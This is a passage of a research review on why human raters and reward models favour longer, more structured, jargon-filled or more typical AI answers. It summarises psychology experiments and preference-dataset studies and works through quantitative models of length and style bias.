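Väth and colleagues report two studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the same finding between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. The second study, conducted online, had 430 participants and covered all 18 of the original findings. Here, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Ratings differed between findings about as much as between good and bad explanations, so testing a single text can easily give a misleading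 result.

Bennett and McLaughlin also found the effect in a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. It was small but clear among laypeople. Such effects tend to be stronger when people can compare the same material with and without the neuroscience, much as a rater chooses between two AI answers.

Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, but several studies that Väth and colleagues cite show that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, in which a brain image had little or no effect on how convincing the accompanying text was. This counts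 against an explanation based on visual stimulation, because a striking picture should excite readers at least as much as a sentence about the frontal lobe.

### Adding jargon and replacing plain words

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, investigated why jargon helps in some experiments and hurts in others. They noticed that the experiments differed in whether they used poor or complete explanations, whether they asked how satisfying or how comprehensible an explanation was, and whether they added jargon to a text or replaced plain words with it. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three factors in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

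One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation just restated that crushing the candy can produce light, while the complete one explained that crushing creates static electricity and the candy absorbs and re-emits the energy. The jargon versions mentioned charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. The table shows how much jargon changed average ratings. Asterisks mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

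| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it usually made explanations harder to understand. Adding jargon to circular explanations closed less than half of the satisfaction gap between them and complete ones. Readers may therefore prefer a circular explanation with jargon to one without it, but still prefer a complete explanation to either.

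Cruz and Lombrozo propose that when readers notice a gap in an explanation, they assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. In their experiments, jargon increased readers' satisfaction with circular explanations, largely because readers reported fewer gaps in them. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also had this effect, so readers cannot have been learning from the terms themselves. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but that cannot fully explain the increase in satisfaction, because jargon did the same in complete explanations without making readers more satisfied.

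Asking people to explain the phenomenon themselves weakened the effect. Their satisfaction with explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points afterwards, while their satisfaction with plain ones rose slightly. The researchers analysed a subset of the explanations people wrote, and 78% of those written after reading jargon contained none of it.

These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words throughout texts that already made sense, and jargon does the most harm to such texts. Eriksson, like Weisberg and colleagues, added something to the original text but left it readable. Eriksson's results fit less well, because his abstracts were not circular. But an abstract leaves out most of the research that readers have to judge, and they may have taken the equation as a sign that the omitted research was rigorous.

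### From obscurity to depth

In a 2010 essay, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described how an obscure writer can seem profound, and called this the guru effect. Readers who trust an author assume that a difficult passage is worth understanding. If they can't understand it, they may conclude that the idea is deep rather than badly explained. They may then work hard to find an interpretation and credit the author with whatever they find. Admirers can strengthen one another's belief, since each takes the others' respect for the text as evidence that it means something.

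Oppenheimer points out that people usually expect writers to express themselves as clearly as they can. So when a text is hard to follow, readers infer that its subject is hard and that the writer, having mastered it, is probably clever. This inference fails when the writer could have been clearer.

The Descartes experiment is a rough test of the guru effect, because half of the readers knew that a famous philosopher had written the passage. If readers see obscurity as depth when they trust the author, the more complex translation should have done better, or at least lost less, among those who knew. It lowered ratings by 0.9 points among those readers and by 0.7 among the rest. The experiment can't rule out the guru effect, because it had only 39 readers and the passage may not have been obscure enough to produce it. But the result suggests that a trusted name is not always enough to make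 difficult wording an advantage.

### Length as a sign of quality

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites several studies in which people preferred longer explanations. How carefully people read partly determines whether they treat length itself as a cue or respond to the added content. Psychologists studied this in the 1980s by varying the number of arguments in a persuasive message.

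Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam, which some students thought might affect them and others thought would not. In one experiment, students who thought the exam would not affect them agreed more after reading three strong and three weak arguments than after reading either set of three alone. For students who thought it might affect them, adding the weak arguments to the strong ones did not increase agreement. In a second experiment, the number of arguments had more effect on the students who expected to be unaffected than on the others, and the quality of the arguments had less.

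Shelly Chaiken (1980) found what looks like the opposite. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, regardless of whether they found the writer likeable. Students who expected no discussion were influenced by likeability but not by the number of arguments. The two studies are compatible if the students expecting a discussion read the additional arguments and found them good, while the others relied on likeability as an easier cue. A preference for the longer message is therefore not in itself a sign of careless reading. To tell whether readers are responding to length or content, an experimenter also has to vary the quality of the extra material.

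Marking essays is closer to rating AI answers. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, note that most earlier studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between an essay's length and its mark. They analysed 2,389 essays in English by German and Swiss secondary students, which trained raters had marked from 0 to 5. The students' background and proficiency in English explained 38% of the variation in marks. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

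The extra 24 percentage points are not all bias. The measure of proficiency combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own ratings of their English writing. It did not directly measure how well they could develop an argument in thirty minutes, which raters also had to judge. Students who are good at this often write more.

Fleckenstein and colleagues then asked 84 trainee teachers to mark nine essays each. They had selected short, medium and long essays that trained raters had given the same marks. The trainees gave the long essays lower marks than the short ones, the opposite of what would be expected if they overvalued length. Short essays averaged 3.11, medium ones 2.78 and long ones 2.70. The difference was largest for essays that the trained raters had considered poor, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

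The result is hard to interpret because the trained raters' marks served as the measure of quality. If trained raters give extra credit for length, a long essay with a mark of 3 must be worse in other respects than a short essay with the same mark, so the trainees might have been right to mark the long one lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length, because the trained raters had far more experience. However, experience does not guarantee that raters weigh length correctly, and two earlier studies they cite found a slightly stronger correlation between length and marks among experienced raters than among novices.

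The same review describes automated systems that developers built to predict human marks. In one study, a model that used only the word count and its square explained 53% of the variation in human ratings. In another, standard scoring models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

### When relying on a cue is reasonable

A reader who can't fully check a text may do better by taking its length into account. Suppose the quality of answers, $q$, varies around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. The reader has two imperfect indications of it, both measured as differences from the average. One is length, $L = q + e_L$, where $e_L$ is random noise with a variance of 4. The other is an impression of the content, $C = q + e_C$, where the noise has a variance of $s$. The better the reader can check the content, the smaller $s$ is. If all these quantities follow independent normal distributions,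 Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of quality as

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\frac{1}{4}L + \frac{1}{s}C}{1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{s}}.$$

An expert who can check the content well might have $s = 0.25$, which gives a weight of 0.25/5.25, or about 0.05, on length and 0.76 on content. A novice who can hardly check it might have $s = 10$, which gives a weight of 0.25/1.35, or about 0.19, on length and 0.07 on content. Both use the evidence as well as they can, but when two answers give the same impression of their content and one is two units longer, the expert's estimate is 0.10 higher for the longer answer and the novice's is 0.37 higher.

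This fits several experimental results. Readers with mathematical training can check an equation, and readers with a personal stake have a reason to check arguments, so both groups should rely less on cues. A complete explanation gives readers more content to judge, which may be why adding jargon doesn't make it more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo also argue that finding jargon satisfying need not be irrational, since readers may reasonably expect experts to understand terms that they themselves do not.

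Relying on length becomes an error when readers give it more weight than the evidence justifies. They may count it twice. If a long answer also seems more thorough because it is long, then $L$ and $C$ are no longer independent, and the formula gives length too much influence. Readers may also rely on length when they could easily check the answer, such as when a quick search would show that a claim is false.

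The most serious error arises once writers learn to produce the cue. Suppose some writers start padding their answers, whether good or bad, and this raises the noise in length from 4 to 20. The novice should now reduce the weight on length from 0.19 to 0.04. The old weight on length used to improve the novice's judgement, but a novice who keeps the old weights will now have an average squared error of 1.29. That is worse than the error of 1 from calling every answer average without considering length or content.

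A student who writes three pages under time pressure has shown some fluency and knowledge. A language model can easily produce three pages on almost any topic, so length is weaker evidence of knowledge in its answers. The same is true of technical vocabulary. Raters who judge AI answers as they would human writing may overvalue both.

### Raters' taste for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply fluency theory to preference labels. They argue that raters favour typical text, which is familiar and predictable, and that this contributes to mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving much the same answer even when many others would be acceptable. Their example is a model that tells the same joke every time someone asks for one about coffee.

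They measure typicality by the probability that a base model, a language model without preference training, gives to an answer. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

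To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's odds of being judged more helpful rose by 42% to 47% with each one-standard-deviation increase in its relative typicality.

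Equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness, because one can be clearer or more complete than another. The analysis also did not adjust for length. It used the average log-probability per token, which often rises as a text gets longer, because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. Some of the apparent preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for longer text.

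Readers' preference for typical text can conflict with their preference for complexity. Novelty and rare words make a text less predictable, which should raise its arousal potential and lower its typicality. But surface complexity is often conventional, so both preferences can favour the same answer. A long answer with a heading, five bullet points and a closing summary has many visible parts and is highly predictable. Raters who choose it may like its elaboration or its familiarity.

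The link from typicality to mode collapse is less certain than the estimate of $\alpha$. In theory, training on this reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, training would change the probabilities of two equally good jokes from 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. But the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimates of $\alpha$ are for the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.03, which would hardly change the model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that mode collapse is not inevitable, and that some models' output is more varied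 than the human text it is meant to match.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what arousal, fluency and quality cues each predict when raters choose between answers with the same content. Unfamiliar jargon is the clearest test because fluency and quality cues predict opposite effects. Lists are a poor test because all three could explain a preference for them.

| | Arousal | Fluency | Quality cues |
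|---|---|---|---|
| More length | Ratings rise, then fall | Ratings fall if the extra words make reading harder | Ratings rise if raters link length with effort or knowledge |
| Lists and headings | Ratings rise, then fall as the page becomes too busy | Ratings rise if the layout makes reading easier | Ratings rise if the layout suggests careful work |
| Jargon | Ratings rise, then fall | Ratings fall unless raters know the terms | Ratings rise, mostly where an explanation has gaps |
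| More expertise in the rater | The preferred level of complexity rises as the material becomes familiar | Jargon does less harm | Cues matter less |
| More time to read | The preferred level of complexity may rise as novelty wears off | First impressions of ease matter less | Cues matter less if raters use the time to check |

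## What people reward when they rate AI answers

Large collections of ratings from ordinary use show that people tend to choose the longer or more structured of two AI answers, though usually by a modest margin. Experiments are needed to tell whether this preference is a mistake, and few researchers have run them with human raters.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

In late 2023, researchers asked people around the world to rate answers from AI chatbots for a dataset called PRISM. Participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, helpfulness, safety and creativity. Each then held about six conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

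Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people said they wanted in a survey with what they rewarded in their ratings. They analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated, and computed 12 features from the text of each. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For example, they measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey.

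They compared each answer only with other answers the same person had rated for the same message. Because better models might also write more, they adjusted for which model wrote each answer, as well as for the answer's position on the screen and the other features. The table shows how many points an answer gained for each extra standard deviation of a feature.

| Feature | In the survey? | Points |
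|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings but explained only a small part of the variation in them. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation among answers to the same message. Adding the seven surveyed features raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%. These figures may somewhat understate how much length matters, because some models tend to write longer answers and the analysis attributes that difference to the model.

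The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. Many participants were therefore choosing between a sentence or two and a full paragraph, where extra words are likely to be useful. Their written comments support this, since at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, compared with at least 7% who asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because Chen and colleagues' keyword rules caught only about a fifth of these requests.

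People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated answers in other conversations, including later ones. So part of the preference for length is a personal taste that people can describe, much as some viewers of grey patterns prefer complex ones and others prefer simple ones. Personal tastes are hard to use in practice, since information about an individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved them by 1.11.

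People also gave more weight to length when their own message was long or the topic was controversial. The first seems sensible, since a detailed question often needs a detailed answer. Answers on controversial topics may need more room to cover several views, but they are also hard to check, and we would expect raters to rely most on quality cues when they can't easily check an answer.

After each conversation, participants judged how factual and informative their top-rated answer was. The longer the answer was relative to the alternatives, the more factual and informative they tended to judge it. The count of numbers and capitalised words made almost no difference. Participants may have taken length as a sign of information, or the longer answers may really have told them more.

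### Structure, confidence and formality

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined a wider range of features in PRISM and two other datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for one of two answers. The other, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two non-experts. For each pair, a language model decided which answer had more of a given feature, or that the feature did not distinguish them. The researchers then looked at which answer people had chosen.

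Their main measure, strength, combines how often a feature differs between two answers with how often people choose the answer that has more of it. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the feature differs. If $a$ is the share of those pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the feature, then

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}.$$

When one answer was more structured than the other, PRISM participants chose it 73% of the time and Chatbot Arena visitors chose it 62% of the time. But this choice arose much more often in the arena, where structured formatting had a relevance of 0.71, compared with 0.20 in PRISM. Most PRISM conversations concerned values or controversial topics, and few answers used lists. As a result, structured formatting had a higher strength in the arena (0.17) than in PRISM (0.09).

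If answers differed only in structure, a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn a bonus for structure of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, about 0.99, from the PRISM labels and about 0.49 from the arena labels, even though PRISM has the lower strength.

The table shows how often people chose the answer with more of each feature, with the relevance in brackets. The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

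| Feature | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 58% (0.96) | 64% (0.94) | 68% (0.96) |
| More structured formatting | 62% (0.71) | 73% (0.20) | 75% (0.47) |
| More confident statements | 62% (0.43) | 61% (0.44) | 65% (0.22) |
| More formal language | 53% (0.46) | 65% (0.59) | 62% (0.37) |

Every figure is above 50%, but most are far from 100%. Even in MultiPref, people chose the less verbose answer about a third of the time. Signs of learning were too rare to affect many choices. For example, one answer used more mathematical notation than the other in only 6% of the arena pairs, and visitors chose that answer about 60% of the time.

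The language model's labels seem reliable for these purposes. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, and where they and the model both saw a difference, they agreed with the model 95% of the time about which answer was more verbose and 89% of the time about which was more structured. However, the preference percentages do not adjust for other differences between the answers. A structured answer may also be longer or come from a better model. In PRISM, at least, lists and headings were still associated with higher ratings after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length and model.

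### Why correlations cannot separate padding from detail

Not every dataset shows a clear preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined HH-RLHF, an early collection of about 169,000 preference labels from Anthropic. The chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. But the two answers in most pairs were nearly equal in length, so the small difference doesn't show that the raters were indifferent to length.

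A strong correlation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that an answer's rating depends on its length, $L$, and on the useful information in it, $I$, both measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{rating} = \beta L + \gamma I + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\beta$ is what raters give for length itself and $\gamma$ is what they give for information. If length and information have a correlation of $\rho$, and a researcher measures only length, the estimated effect of length will be $\beta + \rho\gamma$. With $\rho = 0.7$, three very different groups of raters would all produce the 5.56 points that Chen and colleagues found:

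| What the raters care about | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length | 5.56 | 0 | 5.56 |
| Only information | 0 | 7.94 | 5.56 |
| Information, but they dislike extra words | −2 | 10.8 | 5.56 |

Only the first group overvalues length, and the third would rate padded answers lower. Researchers could separate the groups by adjusting for how much information each answer contains if they could measure that well, but counting numbers and capitalised words is far too crude. They can use counterfactual pairs to find out which group the raters belong to, but collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

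### Reversing which answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to changing only length. They asked 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions asked for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, nuance and willingness to take a position.

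When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have appeared to recognise quality almost perfectly. Excellent answers were typically about 1.4 times as long as good ones and twice as long as intermediate ones.

To separate length from quality, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge new versions of pairs they had already compared. Each excellent answer stayed the same. The model wrote a new version of the weaker answer, with the same quality instructions but a much higher word count, so that it was now longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter before. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000.

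The lawyers originally chose the excellent answer in 70.3% of these 300 comparisons. After the reversal, they chose it in 43.7%. This was a fall of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1), so length, or something that changed along with it, affected their choices.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference was due to length by assuming that length had an equal and opposite effect after the reversal and that nothing else changed. If $Q$ is the advantage of the excellent answer for reasons other than length, and $L$ is now the advantage of being longer, the shares choosing the excellent answer are

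$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $2L = 0.267$, so $L$ is about 13.3 percentage points. The excellent answer's original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. The confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94% and does not account for similarities between judgements of the same task.

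This estimate may be off because it assumes that nothing but length changed. A model that has to write three times as much about a contract will probably cover more issues, and some of them may be useful to a lawyer. If this extra content reduced the excellent answer's advantage by 10 points, length itself would account for only $(26.7 - 10)/2$, or 8.3 points, which is 41% of the original advantage instead of 66%. If the extra text was repetitive and made the weaker answer worse, length's share would be higher than 66%.

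The word "excellent" also describes the instructions given to the model, and no independent measure confirms that those answers were better. An experienced lawyer reviewed the method, and GPT-5.4 usually preferred the answers that were meant to be better, but those answers were also longer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lawyers respond strongly to length and the features that accompany it, but weaker evidence that they overvalue length.

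The lawyers seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the answers were closest in length, 67.1% and 70.7% in the two middle groups, and 65.7% when the lengths differed most. The drop in the last group could easily be due to chance, although the pattern resembles the top of an inverted U.

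### Padding and detail at the same length

In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) varied the information in photo captions while keeping length the same. They had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of each human-written caption. One combined details from five people's captions of the same photograph, and the other repeated a single caption in more words.

For example, one caption described three girls playing a video game together. The detailed version added that they were young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels. The padded version began, "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". Another padded caption explained what a hot dog is.

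Thirty people each saw 30 photographs, with two descriptions of each, and chose the description they would want if they could not see the picture. They preferred detailed descriptions to padded ones that the researchers had matched for length. The estimated odds of choosing a padded description were about a quarter of the odds of choosing a detailed one. Participants also preferred the detailed descriptions to the short originals after the researchers adjusted for length.

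So people do not treat all extra words alike. But because raters often use length as a shortcut, the researchers warned participants in the instructions that a long description might contain less information than a short one, and asked them to take this into account. Without the warning, participants might have paid less attention to what the extra words meant. The main comparison also used descriptions of matched length, so it cannot show whether people would choose a padded description over a short one with the same content, which is the choice that matters most for length bias.

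Kapur and colleagues also tested whether longer descriptions are more informative. They used a computer model to rank 5,000 photographs by how well each matched a description, and treated the description as more specific the higher the correct photograph ranked. Among the captions people wrote, longer ones were more specific, but this was not true of the padded captions or the descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly from the photographs. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its descriptions slightly more specific. These results fit the earlier suggestion that length is weaker evidence of quality in AI writing than in human writing.

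### Confidence and jargon

Experiments on other surface features of AI answers are scarcer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. This is clearer evidence of a mistake than a preference for confident answers would be, because researchers can check factual errors independently. Findeis and colleagues found a preference for confident statements in all three datasets they examined. The 2024 study makes that preference harder to dismiss as a preference for accuracy, although more confident answers may be more accurate on average.

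The best evidence on jargon still comes from the psychology experiments in which it made circular explanations more satisfying but had no such effect on complete explanations. The ratings of AI answers add little, because formal language is a poor proxy for jargon. An answer can be formal without using any specialist terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements of counterfactual pairs that differed in jargon, but mainly as a standard for judging reward models.

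### How the three explanations compare

The preference for structured formatting fits all three explanations, but processing fluency does not easily explain why people prefer longer answers or why they disliked padded captions. Kapur and colleagues found that neither readability scores nor word frequency predicted people's choices, and the preference for detail remained after adjusting for both. With only 30 participants, they could have missed a small effect.

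The arousal explanation remains untested because none of these researchers measured how excited or interested people felt. The lawyers' results give it little support. The lawyers chose the lengthened answers more than half the time, even though these were longer than any version they had seen before in the same pair. If people like answers less beyond some length, these answers had not clearly reached it. Arousal also does not obviously explain why people would prefer a detailed caption to a padded one of the same length, unless the details made it more interesting.

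Reliance on quality cues is the explanation that fits best overall, because such cues should matter most where content is hard to check. The lawyers had long documents about complicated legal questions, and length had a large effect. People in the caption experiment could check every detail against the photograph beside it, and they rejected padding. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, their instructions and how the researchers changed the text, so the contrast supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

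On this evidence, raters probably overvalue length when answers are long and hard to check. The case is much weaker for ordinary questions with short answers, because people often want the extra detail and some ask for it. It is also unclear whether raters overvalue structure, since no experiment here changed the layout while keeping the words the same.

### What expertise and checking change

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of answers, which allows a fairly direct test of whether experts rely less on length and structure as cues. Findeis and colleagues' figures imply that experts chose the more verbose answer about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. For the more structured answer, the shares were about 74% and 77%. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and they may instead reflect experts needing less explanation than other people.

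Expertise alone does not stop raters from being swayed by length. The lawyers had years of relevant experience, yet reversing the lengths of the answers removed their preference for the supposedly better one. They could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median was under two minutes. In half of the original pairs, the answers differed by about 600 words or more, so reading just the longer answer would often have taken more than two minutes. Many of the lawyers must have skimmed, and Yang and colleagues suggest that their speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

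However, more time would not necessarily help. Participants in the caption experiment spent about 10 minutes on 30 pairs, or 20 seconds on each, and still preferred detail to padding. They could tell whether a description was informative by glancing at the photograph, whereas a lawyer has to go back to the contract to check an answer.

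## How a reward model learns to favour elaborate answers

A reward model that learns from people's modest preferences for length and structure can favour these features almost every time. It can also learn to favour a feature that raters never cared about, if the feature tends to accompany something they did care about.

### From a tendency to a firm choice

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers used a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model could detect nothing else about the answers, training would give it bonuses of

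$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64 \text{ for a list}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18 \text{ for jargon}.$$

Both bonuses predict the labels accurately. A lead of 0.18 gives the answer with jargon a 54% chance of winning, the same rate as in the labels. But developers mostly use the scores to pick the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead. If two answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon scores 0.18 higher and is picked every time.

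Real answers also differ in other ways. Suppose these differences add a normally distributed amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, to the gap between the scores. An answer with a bonus of $w$ then wins with probability $\Phi(w/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Spread of other differences, $s$ | Answer with jargon wins | Answer with a list wins |
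|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 96% | almost 100% |

Surface features matter most when the answers are otherwise similar, as they often are when one language model answers the same prompt several times.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide figures for a check on real data. They counted formatting patterns in 700,000 preference pairs and tested FsfairX, an existing reward model trained on those pairs. For each pattern, they took 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and recorded which version scored higher. The middle column below comes from their counts.

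| Pattern | Share of answers with the pattern that were the preferred ones | How often FsfairX favoured the version with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 58% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

For all six patterns, the reward model had the same preference as the labels, but more strongly. The middle column somewhat understates the preference in the labels because it includes pairs in which both answers had the pattern. The size of that preference doesn't determine the size of the reward model's bias, since bold type and lists have nearly the same share in the labels but the model's bias is very different for each.

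A model may not learn to use a surface feature even when that feature correlates with the labels in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited surface features out of texts to see whether text classifiers' predictions changed. On one dataset, BERT relied on nine of the ten features tested, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. In a test on sentiment, the classifiers used none of the features that correlated with the labels. A reward model's bias therefore has to be measured in the model itself rather than inferred from its training data.

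### Credit for quality that a feature only accompanies

Labels don't record raters' reasons, so a Bradley–Terry model has to infer them from patterns across many similar pairs, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. If two properties usually occur together, the model can attribute the effects of both to the one that is easier to detect.

Raters who care only about accuracy can still choose answers with lists more often than answers without them. Suppose these raters choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time, and that when only one answer uses a list, it is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, perhaps because better language models write more lists. The raters will then choose the list in $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$ of these pairs, which is almost exactly the rate in the Skywork data.

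The bonus that a reward model learns from these pairs depends on how well it can recognise accuracy:

| How often the model can tell which answer is more accurate | Bonus for a list |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even a model that identifies the more accurate answer 90% of the time keeps over 60% of the bonus for lists. The bonus improves predictions only while answers with lists tend to be more accurate, just as length helps a novice judge quality only while longer answers tend to be better.

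Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long mathematics solutions. When a correct and an incorrect solution were similar in length, the model did no better than chance at picking the correct one, which fits this account.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD has synthetic labels. The paper measured how often the label favoured the longer answer, and how strongly a reward model's scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

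| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

WebGPT had the weakest tilt towards length but the strongest correlation between length and score, and length alone accounted for about half of the variation in scores ($0.72^2 = 0.52$). The reward model's low accuracy suggests that it had learned little else about what raters wanted, so even a small bonus for length could dominate the scores.

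Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs of answers during training. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually had the higher one, including in most of the confident mistakes. They suspect that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer is preferred, disproportionately influences what the model learns.

A reward model's preference for elaborate answers can outweigh its preference for correct ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched,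 and 42.4% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

If the gaps between scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each case, these rates imply that correct answers led by an average of 0.54 standard deviations when the styles matched. A more elaborate style shifted the average gap by between 0.61 and 0.73 standard deviations. Style therefore affected scores slightly more than correctness did, at least for the differences in this benchmark.

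### What people and reward models choose when one feature changes

None of these results shows whether people would have made the same choices, so Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people and models on the same counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrote each answer to have more of one feature, such as length. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature, producing the plain version. Both texts in a pair were therefore rewrites, which should reduce any difference due to rewriting itself.

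They made such pairs for length, structure and jargon, and used other questions to make pairs for vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, though the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them all on the second version of the Skywork collection. The three LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

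The table gives two measures, averaged over the four reward models. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated if it prefers the feature in different pairs.

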